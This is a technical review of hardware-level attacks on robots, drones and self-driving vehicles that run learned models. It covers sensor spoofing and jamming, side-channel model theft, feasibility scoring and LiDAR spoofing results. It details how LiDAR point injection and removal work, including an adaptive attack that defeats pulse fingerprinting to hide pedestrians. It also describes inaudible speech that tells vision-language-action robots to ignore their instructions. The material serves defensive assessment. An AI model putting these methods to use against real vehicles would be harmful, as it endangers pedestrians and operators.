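# Hardware-level attacks on embodied AI systems: assessing and protecting sensors, actuators and onboard models

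## The parts of an embodied system and how hardware attacks reach them

An embodied AI system is a physical machine, such as a robot, a drone or a self-driving vehicle, that relies at least partly on a learned model to choose its actions. A hardware-level attack works through the machine's physical parts. Without needing a password or a software flaw, an attacker can aim a laser at a camera, play a tone that shakes a motion sensor, radiate interference into a motor's control wire, or record the power that the onboard chip draws while running the model.

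Some of the earliest work concerned medical implants. In *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) trace perhaps the first electromagnetic case to 2009, when researchers designing a security protocol for implants noticed that a radio signal could induce a current in an ultrasound receiver, as if a sound had arrived. By 2013 another team had fed false heart signals to cardiac devices. Later work covered drones, cameras and cars. Tests on robots that run large learned models are much more recent. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe *Phantom Menace* as the first systematic study of physical sensor attacks on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which map camera images and instructions to robot actions.

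### One control cycle

A robot acts in a loop, and an attacker's openings are easiest to find by following that loop. A hypothetical delivery robot, for example, travels at 1.5 metres a second. It carries a LiDAR, which turns 10 times a second and measures distance with laser light to produce a cloud of 3D points. It also has a stereo camera, a receiver for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) such as GPS and Galileo, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which combines accelerometers and gyroscopes and takes 1,000 samples a second. A small onboard graphics processor, the edge GPU, runs the model that steers the robot. Four wheel motors receive commands as electrical pulses whose width sets the speed. During each LiDAR turn, the robot travels 15 centimetres and the IMU takes 100 samples.

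Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), write such a loop as a chain of functions. Perception turns the state of the surroundings into observations, oₜ = P(sₜ). Planning combines the user's instruction u with all observations so far, Oₜ, into a plan, pₜ = G(u, Oₜ), and the policy turns the observations and plan into an action, aₜ = Π(Oₜ, pₜ). Control uses the robot's own state, xₜ, to convert the action into commands that the body can carry out, cₜ = K(aₜ, xₜ). Execution then produces the next state, xₜ₊₁ = E(xₜ, cₜ). In a VLA model, one network handles both planning and policy. As written, no function in the chain checks oₜ against the world, so a false observation leads to a wrong command even when every later function computes correctly.

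Suppose a bin stands ten metres ahead of the robot. The LiDAR sends out laser light, which bounces off the bin and returns. Daylight from the bin enters both camera lenses, the IMU registers the shaking of the chassis, and the GNSS receiver picks up faint satellite signals. An attacker within range can add light, sound or radio waves to these inputs without touching the robot. Each sensor then sends its values to the computer over a cable, which an attacker can also target. Electromagnetic interference (EMI) on the link between a camera and its processor can remove lines of the picture, leaving coloured strips, or join pieces of different frames. Lu and colleagues tested both effects on a robot arm.

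Sensor fusion software then combines the readings into one estimate of where the robot is and what surrounds it. An attacker can reach this step through a false reading or through the computer that runs the software. That computer is more exposed than a server in a locked room. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) notes that people can often get close enough to edge devices, such as drones and smart cameras, to attach a probe to a power line or hold one over the chip. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also includes among the points of attack the debug connectors that manufacturers leave on circuit boards, the memory that holds the startup software, and the supply voltage and clock.

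The model's output then travels to the wheels as pulses, and interference that changes the apparent width of a pulse changes the wheels' speed. The early evidence for this is modest. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen record a first electromagnetic attack on an actuator in which a signal matched to a servo's control frequency turned the servo in one direction only, and a slightly different frequency made it jump at random. The experimenters also needed a power amplifier and had wound one of the servo's wires around the source.

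Finally the robot moves, and the next LiDAR scan starts from a new position. A false reading can therefore cause harm one cycle of sensing and movement later. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a review of 71 papers on spoofing robotic vehicles, identifies seven paths from false data to harmful action, two of which go through this cycle twice. In one of them, false motion data triggers unnecessary image stabilisation, which blurs the next picture and makes the vehicle misjudge an object.

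### Where hardware attacks end

A malicious poster or a stolen login can also stop the robot. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts such cases by the first trust boundary the attacker breaks, meaning the earliest point at which information in the robot stops being trustworthy, rather than by the accident that results. If the camera correctly reads a sentence on a poster and the model obeys it, the sensor has worked, but the model has wrongly treated the text as a command, which is prompt injection. If an intruder joins the robot's internal message network and publishes a false speed command, the sensors have again worked, and the natural remedy is cryptographic authentication. In a hardware-level attack on a sensor, the raw signal itself is wrong. The 2026 survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* likewise describes physical signal injection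 as corrupting the data before digital processing begins.

Printed adversarial patches, which are patterns optimised to make a neural network err, are harder to classify. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues built a single physical patch meant to work against VLA models whose design the attacker does not know. Liu and colleagues assign patches to the same attack surface as sensor spoofing, and Xu and colleagues count stickers as camera spoofing. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor vulnerabilities, excludes such attacks because they exploit no weakness in the sensor. Excluding them is the most useful position for someone choosing a defence, because the camera records the patch accurately and a better filter or shield would not help.

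This test is less clear for attacks that use light. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) reports that simple spotlights defeated leading VLA models in simulation, yet a camera that records a spotlit table has recorded it correctly. If the same lamp shines into the lens, the glare arises inside the camera. Lu, Chen and colleagues treat projection onto the scene and projection onto the lens as one sensor attack, partly because the attacker can switch either on and off, unlike a sticker.

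Another test used a hybrid attack, in which a hardware weakness delivers a malicious instruction to the model. Ultrasound or a modulated laser can put speech into a microphone without bystanders hearing it, and the speech in this test told the robot to ignore its instruction and stay still. On a real arm, OpenVLA-OFT fell from 8 successes in 10 to none, while pi0 and pi0-fast still managed 9 in 10, down from 10. The speech reached the model in every case, but the damage depended on how closely the model followed language, so a defender has to address both the hardware weakness and the model's response to speech.

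### What attackers are after

Xiao and colleagues distinguish three aims of attacks on sensors. Jamming overwhelms a sensor so that it gives no usable value. Spoofing makes it report a plausible but false value, such as a clear pavement where the bin stands. Snooping recovers the sensor's reading from outside without changing it, usually from stray emissions; researchers have extracted fingerprints and iris patterns this way. These aims correspond respectively to availability, integrity and confidentiality, the three classic goals of computer security.

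Xu and colleagues exclude jamming from their review because they consider it crude, easy to detect and already addressed by countermeasures. That reasoning holds only if something in the robot detects the jamming. When Lu and colleagues blinded a real robot arm's cameras with a laser, all four VLA models they tested dropped to 0 successes in 10, from 5, 8, 10 and 10. A robot that detected the blinding could at least have stopped. Across the attacks in the study, arms dropped objects, grasped the wrong ones or collided with their surroundings.

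Attacks on the onboard computer aim either to leak information or to cause faults. Leaked information escapes through a side channel, meaning power use, emissions or timing rather than the intended output. Mohammadi and colleagues list three secrets that can escape this way: the neural network's architecture, its parameters, and its inputs, which for a delivery robot include pictures of people's front doors. Extracting a network differs from stealing a cryptographic key because a key is short, while a network may hold billions of numbers. How much an attacker can learn from a recording depends on the leakage model, which is the assumed relation between the data and the power drawn.

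Fault injection disturbs a chip's voltage, clock, memory or circuits to make it compute incorrectly. Mohammadi and colleagues class it as an active form of side-channel attack, since a well-placed fault can also make a chip leak information. For a moving machine, it is better to separate fault injection from attacks that only steal information, because a fault during a computation can change where a robot drives, while copying its model does not affect its driving.

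### Inside a sensor

Xiao and colleagues divide a modern sensor into four parts. The transducer, such as a microphone's diaphragm or a camera's grid of light-sensitive cells, turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. This signal is weak and noisy, so conditioning circuits process it. An amplifier strengthens it, a filter suppresses frequencies that cannot belong to the measurement, and an analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) samples the voltage at fixed intervals and turns each sample into a number. A data link carries the numbers to the computer, and a power supply powers the other parts.

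Interference can enter at each of these parts, through different physical mechanisms. The transducer is exposed to the outside world by design, and *Sensor Security* (2022) stresses that it cannot distinguish legitimate inputs from malicious ones. Any wire between the parts acts as an unintended antenna, most strongly when its length is near a quarter of the incoming wavelength, which for a 10-centimetre wire means a frequency around 750 MHz. Interference can also enter through the power supply, where ripples shift voltages throughout the sensor. A cable carries these ripples further than air carries radio interference of the same strength. An attacker could reach the delivery robot through such a cable at a public charging dock.

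Encryption and signing protect sensor readings on the data link, but they do not stop an attacker from falsifying a reading before it gets there. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen regard this limit as fundamental because no method can authenticate the conversion from a physical quantity to a voltage. Using a sensor that combines everything in one chip with a digital output does not solve the problem either, since sound at the right pitch has disturbed gyroscopes and accelerometers of this type.

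### The out-of-band model

Xiao and colleagues start from the sensor rather than from the signals that might disturb it, because those signals vary in energy, strength, frequency and waveform and have too many combinations to list. They write the intended behaviour of a component as a function, y = f(x), and call it the in-band mapping. A microphone's in-band mapping, for example, turns audible sound into a voltage. Real sensors also respond to kinds or ranges of signal that their designers did not mean them to measure, and such a response is called an out-of-band vulnerability.

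A sensor can respond to two kinds of signal it was not designed to measure. An out-of-range signal is the right kind of energy at the wrong strength or frequency, such as ultrasound at a microphone or a dazzling laser at a camera. A cross-field signal is the wrong kind of energy, such as laser light at a microphone. Cross-field effects also make snooping possible, because current in a wire radiates and a nearby antenna can pick up what the sensor measured.

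The model then treats every attack as a chain of energy conversions. Xiao and colleagues arrange seven kinds of energy (acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical) in a 7 × 7 grid, where each cell is one conversion. A system is vulnerable if a path leads from the attacker's signal to the electrical column, because the circuits then turn the resulting electrical signal into a digital value. The laser attack on the microphone takes three steps. Light warms the structure (optical to thermal), the heat makes it move (thermal to mechanical), and the movement produces a voltage (mechanical to electrical). If the laser's brightness follows the waveform of a spoken command, the voltage does too, and after amplification and sampling the robot has a recording of a command that nobody spoke.

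Each conversion must also be efficient enough to affect the system, so an assessor can rule out some threats. Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary radio interference seldom disturbs the inside of a micromachined motion sensor, because its parts measure micrometres and only far shorter waves would couple to them. They also found no attack that had used heat, which affects many circuits but is hard to send over a distance or change quickly.

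LiDAR spoofing, the most familiar attack on self-driving cars, acts on the sensor rather than the onboard model. A LiDAR emits a pulse of light and computes the distance to an object as d = c·t/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay before the echo returns. An echo that returns after 67 nanoseconds therefore indicates an object ten metres away. The spoofer sends light of the same wavelength and ordinary brightness, timed to arrive when such an echo would. This signal is in-band because the detector responds to it as designed. The attack works because the LiDAR cannot distinguish the spoofer's light from an echo of its own pulse, and a filter that passed the real echo would also pass the false one. A laser strong enough to blind the same detector, by contrast, is out-of-range.

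The terms vary in the older literature. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) defines in-band signals by frequency alone, so blinding a light sensor with a bright LED is in-band. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen likewise count visible light at a camera as in-band, whatever its strength, and exclude overpowered GNSS signals because the receiver is a radio meant for communication. For the delivery robot, a counterfeit satellite signal is still sensor spoofing because it corrupts a position reading.

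### Three effects that turn interference into data

Once an attacker's signal has become a voltage, it usually has the wrong size or frequency to pass for a measurement, but three ordinary circuit imperfections can change its size or frequency so that it does.

Saturation is the simplest mechanism. Every transducer and amplifier has a largest value it can represent, and for any input x ≥ x_max the output f′(x) stays at a constant c. A steady overload hides the real signal, which is why a bright laser blinds a camera. An alternating overload can also create a false reading. If a circuit clips only the upper half of a wave, the two halves no longer cancel out. For example, a sine wave between −1 and +1 averages zero, but clipping it at +0.5 lowers the average to about −0.11. Later stages pass that offset on as a small constant measurement.

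Nonlinearity is subtler. An ideal amplifier multiplies its input by a constant, but a real one follows a series, y = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …, in which the later terms are small. The squared term mixes frequencies. Suppose two ultrasonic tones, at 40 and 41 kHz, each of strength 1, reach an amplifier with a₀ = 0, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.1. The squared term produces tones at 80, 81 and 82 kHz, a constant offset of 0.1, and a tone at the difference, 1 kHz, also with strength 0.1. A filter that removes everything above 20 kHz then deletes both original tones but keeps the audible one. Doubling the strength of both original tones makes the audible one four times as strong. The order of the parts matters here too, because a filter before the amplifier could weaken the ultrasound before it mixes, while a filter after the amplifier acts only once the false tone has formed.

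Aliasing occurs in the ADC. Sampling at a rate fs captures frequencies up to fs/2, the Nyquist limit. A signal at a higher frequency f appears as a slower one at |f − k·fs|, where k is the nearest whole number to f/fs. At 1,000 samples a second, a vibration of 3,010 Hz looks like one of 10 Hz, and a vibration of 3,000 Hz looks like a constant value, which is a particular problem in gyroscopes. Designers put a low-pass filter before the ADC to prevent this, but the filter weakens fast signals without completely removing them. The simplest filter, made of one resistor and one capacitor, lets through about a tenth of the amplitude of a signal at ten times its cut-off frequency. The ADC's own input circuit also acts as a low-pass filter, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen note that its cut-off is often far above the sampling rate, so it gives little protection against aliasing.

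How strongly a given part shows these effects has to be measured. In one set of experiments, all six ADCs tested, from four manufacturers, turned high-frequency interference into slow, meaningful waveforms. Some did so across a wide band, while for others a 100 Hz shift in the carrier determined whether the waveform came through fully. Datasheets don't show how susceptible a part is, because manufacturers test accuracy with in-band signals and, according to Xiao and colleagues, standard electromagnetic compatibility tests cover only part of the spectrum an attacker could use.

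## Deciding which attackers a robot must withstand

An operator cannot test every sensor, wire and chip against every kind of interference, so the first step is to decide which attacks to test for. That depends on how much damage an attack would do and how easily somebody could carry it out. Ease is harder to judge, because the same attack may be simple for the robot's owner and nearly impossible for a passer-by.

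### Who gets near the robot, and for how long

In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) sort a car's attackers by their access to its components. An owner has unlimited time with the car and can buy spare parts. A workshop has tools and keeps the car for hours or days, while a thief or intruder has minutes to hours. An analyst buys a unit of the same type and studies it in a laboratory for as long as necessary. A remote intruder never touches the hardware but can run code on it and, on some chips, misuse the built-in voltage controls or measuring circuits.

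A delivery robot must also withstand attackers who can only stand near it. Xiao and colleagues found that most sensor researchers assume the attacker cannot touch the victim's device but may have studied an identical one, and judges success from indirect feedback such as a status light or a change in behaviour. Anyone near a robot on a pavement can get this feedback by watching it swerve. At the other extreme, a supplier could implant a malicious circuit before assembly. Breier and Hou exclude this threat because it requires different evidence.

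The access an attacker needs depends on their goal. Someone who wants to cause a collision must reach a particular robot while it is moving among people, and may have only seconds. Someone who wants to copy the model can use any robot of that type, provided they all carry the same network, and can keep it on a bench for weeks. Physical access can also be used for sabotage. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat model of robots that run large language models, includes a device on the camera's cable that alters images before they reach the processor. Owners can also endanger other people, for instance by defeating a speed limiter.

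### Scoring how feasible an attack is

The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, includes an example scale that also works for robots. The analyst adds up points for five things the attacker needs, so a low total means an easy attack.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
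| Knowledge of the target | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Range, equipment size and feedback have no separate rows. Range and equipment size affect the window of opportunity, since an attacker with a heavy amplifier cannot follow a moving robot. Feedback mostly shortens the elapsed time, because an attacker who sees the result can adjust the signal and try again.

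The standard's two quicker methods are unsuitable for hardware. One rates the feasibility of every attack that needs physical access as very low. The other borrows a formula from a scoring system for software flaws, E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U, where V is the attack vector, C the attack's complexity, P the privileges required and U the user's involvement. Physical access sets V at 0.20, and the other three terms multiply to at most 0.556, so E never exceeds 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. As Breier and Hou point out, an open debug port and a well-protected chip then receive the same rating.

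The points scale distinguishes the two, but its result depends heavily on what attackers already know. Breier and Hou score an electromagnetic fault that defeats a check on startup software. The first person to develop the attack needs months and scores 27, which means very low feasibility. A follower with the published procedure and a purchased unit scores 11, which means high feasibility, while one who must remove and refit a part in someone else's vehicle unnoticed scores 21. They recommend rating the follower, since vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026) shows a similar effect for inside knowledge. Its attacker fits a model to recorded data traffic instead of using confidential details of the vehicle, which cuts the total by 13 points and raises feasibility by two bands.

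A difficult attack can also be irrelevant if an easier one would do the same damage. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components. Seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, while four targeted a cryptographic computation. An operator worried about model theft should therefore find out whether a debug connector gives access to the model before paying for a power-analysis test. Once the connector is secured, power analysis may become the easiest remaining attack.

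### Range, cost and size

Xiao and colleagues rated published sensor attacks by how much knowledge of the sensor they require, the greatest range demonstrated, and the cost and size of the equipment.

| Signal and target | Greatest range | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound at microphones | about 20 m | mostly cheap and portable, bulkier at long range |
| Laser at microphones | 25 m | moderate cost, tripod at long range |
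| Dazzling laser at cameras and other light sensors | over 10 m | handheld versions under $100 |
| Sound at motion sensors | 7.7 m | usually needs an audio amplifier |
| Radiated EMI at various sensors | mostly 0.1 m or less | often over $10,000 and bulky |

Attackers can use dazzling lasers, or ultrasound against microphones, without knowing the particular sensor. To disrupt a motion sensor with sound, they must match the frequency at which its parts resonate, and EMI must match a frequency that the wiring picks up. One radiated attack worked from more than ten metres away, using a fixed installation that cost over $10,000, and some attacks along cables have reached that far.

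At these ranges, a bystander who stands still or uses a fixed installation has only seconds to attack. The delivery robot moves at 1.5 metres a second, so it spends at most about 10 seconds within 7.7 metres of a person standing on its route, and 0.13 seconds within 10 centimetres of a radio source. But 1.5 metres a second is walking pace, so an attacker with portable equipment, such as a handheld laser, can walk alongside the robot and stay in range for minutes.

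Attack ranges also grow. Xu and colleagues report that the range of ultrasonic attacks on microphones increased from 1.75 to 19.8 metres over several years. They give a range of 37.58 metres for acoustic attacks on motion sensors using a powerful long-range loudspeaker. This is about five times the distance in Xiao and colleagues' ratings, although a source this loud is hard to hide. The ratings exclude LiDAR spoofing because its signal is in-band, but Xu and colleagues put its possible reach at the LiDAR's own range, commonly up to 100 metres.

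### The dispute over realism

Developers of robot software have often doubted that physical sensor attacks matter. *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) found no countermeasures designed against them in ArduPilot, PX4 or Paparazzi, the most popular open-source control programs for drones and ground robots. When the team reported ten known attacks to the developers, some replied that newer flight boards and well-tuned filters would stop them, and others that hardware designers should solve the problem. Cost, extra hardware and processing time also kept published defences out of use.

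The developers had a point, since the team could at first reproduce only 6 of 12 attacks. Its GPS spoofing failed because the vehicle's receiver also used other satellite systems and data from its motion sensors contradicted the false position. The attack succeeded after the team fitted a GPS-only receiver and changed the software's settings to give GPS more weight.

The 12 attacks were six kinds, each tested at two strengths, the one earlier researchers had demonstrated and a worst case in which the attacker overcomes all sensors of one kind at once. Kim and colleagues built a tool that simulated each flight with and without the attack, so that the effects of wind or ordinary sensor errors would not count as success. The tool varied seven prerequisites: the type of vehicle, its sensors, the control program, the program's version, the flight mode, the settings and the surroundings. On average,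 an attack depended on 4.4 of these. When the prerequisites were met and the signal's strength and timing were tuned, 11 of the 12 attacks succeeded. In 30,059 logs from real users, the team found that an average of 57.08% of the configurations were vulnerable.

Within that average, the results for demonstrated and worst-case attacks differed greatly. In ArduPilot, for which the team had only 101 logs, five of the six demonstrated attacks could not have crashed any logged vehicle. The sixth, interference on the internal data lines, matched 64% of the logs, but the researchers lacked the equipment for it and estimated the sensor errors from another group's video. Worst-case satellite spoofing and worst-case sound matched 58% and 64%, but nobody has demonstrated either on a real vehicle. PX4 was more exposed, with most attacks matching about 61% of its logs, and sound that disturbed only one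 motion sensor was enough to crash a drone.

Knowing the target made a large difference here too. An attacker who knew the vehicle's configuration and could choose the best attack for it could crash 75.3% of the ArduPilot vehicles, compared with 21% for an attacker who did not know it. The study left out the price and availability of equipment, so these percentages are not the chance that an attack will happen.

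Research on self-driving cars has similar gaps. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers and found that, of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only 4 against sensor fusion. Some attacks also require information that an outsider would be unlikely to have, such as the victim's LiDAR image, which one attack uses to tune false satellite signals. Others must keep working from frame to frame, and one team found it much harder to mislead a car's motion prediction over six frames than in one.

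Published attacks are still an incomplete guide to what is possible. Xu and colleagues traced 44 routes that data can take from a sensor, through functions such as object detection and path planning, to the motors. They matched these routes with known spoofing techniques and derived 103 attack vectors. Earlier researchers had carried out 26 of them and had not considered the other 77. Xu and colleagues think that most of the 77 would need only familiar techniques, but they built prototypes for just two scenarios, using a driving dataset and a simulator, so the 77 are best treated as plausible routes rather than working attacks. They also found that 38 of 48 existing works targeted self-driving cars, so the shortage of published attacks on pavement robots may reflect where researchers have looked.

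The evidence supports checking each attack's prerequisites against the robot's configuration. For example, a receiver that uses several satellite systems has some protection against a spoofer that imitates only GPS. Keeping a sensor's model number unpublished adds very little protection, because an attacker can open a similar robot and read it.

### Ranking five threats to the delivery robot

Suppose a company owns the delivery robots and nobody has yet tested their defences. The table below applies the standard's points to five threats, using the kind of rough judgements an assessor would make before testing. Likelihood runs from 1 (very low feasibility) to 4 (high), and consequence from 1 (negligible) to 4 (severe). Multiplying the two scores is a simple substitute for the standard's risk matrix.

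| Threat | Time + expertise + knowledge + window + equipment | Likelihood | Consequence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser dazzles the camera | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| False satellite signals divert the robot | 4 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 18 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Thief copies the model from power recordings | 4 + 6 + 0 + 10 + 4 = 24 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Sound disturbs the IMU | 1 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
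| Radio interference alters the motor pulses | 4 + 6 + 0 + 10 + 7 = 27 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The laser ranks first because it is cheap and requires no skill, and because nobody has shown that the robot stops when its camera is blinded. If a test showed that it did, the laser's consequence score would fall to 2 and its overall score to 8, below satellite spoofing. Spoofing gets 6 for expertise because the receiver uses Galileo as well as GPS. The sound attack is feasible but ranks low because a ground vehicle in Kim and colleagues' experiments kept driving normally under an attack that crashed a drone. A robot that steers mainly by its gyroscope would need a higher consequence score for sound.

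The order changes if the same company flies drones or sells its ground robots to customers.

| Threat | Company's ground robot | Company's drone | Ground robot sold to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser at the camera | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| False satellite signals | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Copying the model | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Sound at the IMU | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Interference with the motors | 3 | 4 | 3 |

For the drone, the sound attack rises from fourth place to joint first. The attacker can get close only around take-off and landing, which lowers the likelihood to 3, but losing control in the air raises the consequence to 4. A second IMU with a different resonant frequency would reduce that risk. In ArduPilot, the demonstrated sound attack could not crash vehicles that had a spare IMU. The laser attack's score falls to 9 because the attacker now has to track a flying target.

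Selling the ground robot raises the score for model theft to 9, because a buyer has unlimited time with the machine. The window drops from 10 points to 0, which lowers the total from 24 to 14. This entry is the least certain. Its points for time and expertise are those Breier and Hou assign to a first attack on an unprotected cipher, and copying a whole network may take longer. If it took six months, the total would be 27 and the score 3. If somebody published a method that a proficient buyer could repeat within a week, the total would be 8 and the score 12. Breier and Hou don't count resistance that nobody has demonstrated, so under their rule the manufacturer should plan for 12 until a test shows otherwise.

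## Assessing LiDAR, radar and ultrasonic sensors

LiDAR, radar and ultrasonic sensors all measure distance by sending out a signal and timing its echo. An attacker can make a sensor detect an obstacle that isn't there by returning a convincing echo at the wrong moment, or hide a real obstacle by overwhelming its echo. The difficulty depends mostly on how closely the attacker must match the sensor's timing, which varies greatly between sensor models.

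### What the attacker has to time

A LiDAR calculates distance as d = ct/2, so each nanosecond of delay adds about 15 centimetres to the measurement. If the true echo from a bin ten metres away arrives after 67 nanoseconds and a stronger false pulse arrives after 167, the LiDAR records the bin as 25 metres away.

Direction also depends on timing, but requires much less precision. At 10 turns a second, the delivery robot's LiDAR takes 0.28 milliseconds to turn through one degree. To fake a car-shaped cluster of points, an attacker must match the LiDAR's rotation to within a fraction of a millisecond and time each pulse to within a few nanoseconds.

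If an attacker receives a LiDAR pulse and sends back a copy, the false point can appear no closer to the vehicle than the attacker's own device. This limited the first LiDAR spoofing attack, in 2015. To place an obstacle between the device and the vehicle, the attacker must fire before the LiDAR's pulse reaches the device, which requires synchronising with the LiDAR. A light sensor detects the LiDAR's beam as it sweeps past, the attacker compares its timing with the known scan pattern of that model, and a signal generator triggers the attacker's laser at the predicted moments. The method fails if the LiDAR's firing pattern is unpredictable.

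Hiding an object needs less precision, because its points can go anywhere outside the object. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) introduced a high-frequency removal attack that sends pulses faster than the LiDAR fires. At least one pulse falls within every measurement, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scan pattern. If a false pulse arrives every microsecond, each real point moves to a random distance between 0 and 150 metres along its beam. The LiDAR discards points that land outside its working range, and the rest no longer form a recognisable shape.

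### Results on older and newer LiDARs

Nearly all the early evidence comes from one LiDAR, the Velodyne VLP-16. In 2017 researchers could inject about 10 false points into its scans, and by 2019 Cao and colleagues had reached about 60. A nearby car normally produces around 2,000 points, so Cao's team searched for a small pattern that the detection network would mistake for a car. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues report in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving* that the attack succeeded about 75% of the time against Apollo, an open-source driving system, but required precise aim and perfect knowledge of the network's weights.

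The 2019 result is now mainly of historical interest. Sato and colleagues examined nine LiDARs, three older and six newer. With better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16 across about 80 degrees. Individual points were off by about 10 centimetres within a scan, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans. That is accurate enough to draw a complete car, so the attacker no longer has to exploit a weakness in the network. But of the seven LiDARs in the table, the attackers could choose the pattern only on the VLP-16.

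| LiDAR | Relevant feature | False points injected | Real points removed in the attacked area |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 (older) | none | 6,523, in a chosen pattern | 78% |
| VLP-32c (older) | fires two lasers at once | 9,711, only in pairs | 72% |
| Horizon | random timing | 19,182, at random distances | 80% |
| Helios | random timing | 3,203, at random distances | 25% |
| L515 | random timing | 321, at random distances | 91% |
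| OS1-32 | random timing | 28, at random distances | 44% |
| XT32 | pulse fingerprinting | 113, a random subset | 2% |

The figures for the OS1-32 and the Helios can mislead an assessor. The OS1-32 looks almost immune, but the team had no laser diode suited to its unusual wavelength. Its 44% refers to a strip less than one degree wide. In the middle of the Helios's very tall field of view, where cars and people appear, the attack removed about as large a share of points as on other models.

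Some of the newer LiDARs are solid-state, which means they steer light with a tiny mirror or illuminate the whole scene at once instead of spinning. The Horizon and the L515 both use such mirrors, and both lost most of their points, so the lack of a spinning head does not by itself make a LiDAR safer.

### What random timing and fingerprinting stop

Timing randomisation varies the interval between a LiDAR's pulses. Manufacturers added it to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, but it also prevents an attacker from predicting the next pulse. The Horizon's intervals vary between 4.0 and 4.3 microseconds. This 300-nanosecond spread makes the distance of a false point uncertain by 45 metres, so a fake car appears as a cloud of points stretched along the LiDAR's beams. Every synchronised attack the team tried failed on the newer models, including one designed to remove objects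 by moving their points inside the LiDAR's minimum range.

The stretched cloud may still cause a false detection, depending on the network that processes the sensor's data. Sato and colleagues applied the measured errors to simulated attacks on five detectors trained on the same dataset. Without randomisation, the attacks created a false car in 80% to 100% of cases. With randomisation, the averages fell to between 16% and 34%. But one detector design, retrained on another dataset, nuScenes, still reported a false car every time. That version could recognise a car from as few as 10 points, which helped it find partly hidden cars but also made it easy to fool with scattered points. The same sensitivity made real cars harder to hide from it. An assessor should therefore test the LiDAR together with the network the robot uses.

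Random timing offers much less protection against high-frequency removal, because some false pulse arrives whenever the LiDAR fires. Pulse fingerprinting addresses this weakness. The LiDAR sends pulses in pairs, varies the gap within each pair, and accepts an echo only if its gap matches. Manufacturers don't publish the details, so the team inferred this scheme from measurements. The chance that a false pulse gets through is roughly min(1, T_α/T_A), where T_α is the error in the gap that the LiDAR tolerates and T_A is the spacing of the attacker's pulses. With a tolerance of 50 nanoseconds and pulses 500 nanoseconds apart, about one attempt in ten succeeds.

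In a driving simulation at 40 km/h, removal attacks that began 18 metres or more from a stationary car caused a crash in all 10 trials with the VLP-16 and all 10 with the Helios, which has random timing. The XT32, which uses fingerprinting, had no crashes at any distance. Fingerprinting was much less effective against injection, because the hundred or so false points that got past it were usually enough for a detector to report a car.

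A more complex fingerprint would need more pulses, but eye-safety rules limit the total light a LiDAR can emit. If a LiDAR splits its permitted power among N pulses, its range falls to roughly 1/√N of its single-pulse range, so four pulses per measurement would halve it. Random timing does not reduce range, which is why Sato's team recommends it for every LiDAR.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving vehicle

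Fingerprinting withstood removal attacks for about a year. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented an adaptive version of the attack in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. It sends pulses at more than 25 times the previous rate. A laser firing that fast normally overheats and loses power, making its false pulses weaker than the true echoes. The adaptive attack therefore fires only while the LiDAR is scanning the object to be hidden, and lets the laser cool for the rest of each rotation, up to 97% of the time. The attacker needs to know roughly when the LiDAR faces the object, which a light sensor can detect, but not when the LiDAR will emit each pulse. In stationary tests on two fingerprinted LiDARs, the adaptive attack removed at least 96% of the points in a region 20 degrees wide, while the ordinary attack removed at most about 20%.

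The team also found a way to aim the attack laser. At 100 metres, a one-degree error misses by 1.7 metres. A detector using an ordinary camera could not find the LiDAR even at 10 metres, but an infrared camera could, because a LiDAR constantly emits infrared light and shows up as a bright spot. A motor then kept the laser pointed at the spot from as far as 110 metres.

For the road test, a person stood beside a private road, 10 metres from the spoofer, while a human driver approached at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The team made four runs at each speed. The Horizon in this test has random timing but no fingerprinting, while the AT128 has fingerprinting and faced the adaptive attack. The results at 60 km/h are below, along with how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack.

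| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: detected without attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: detected without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
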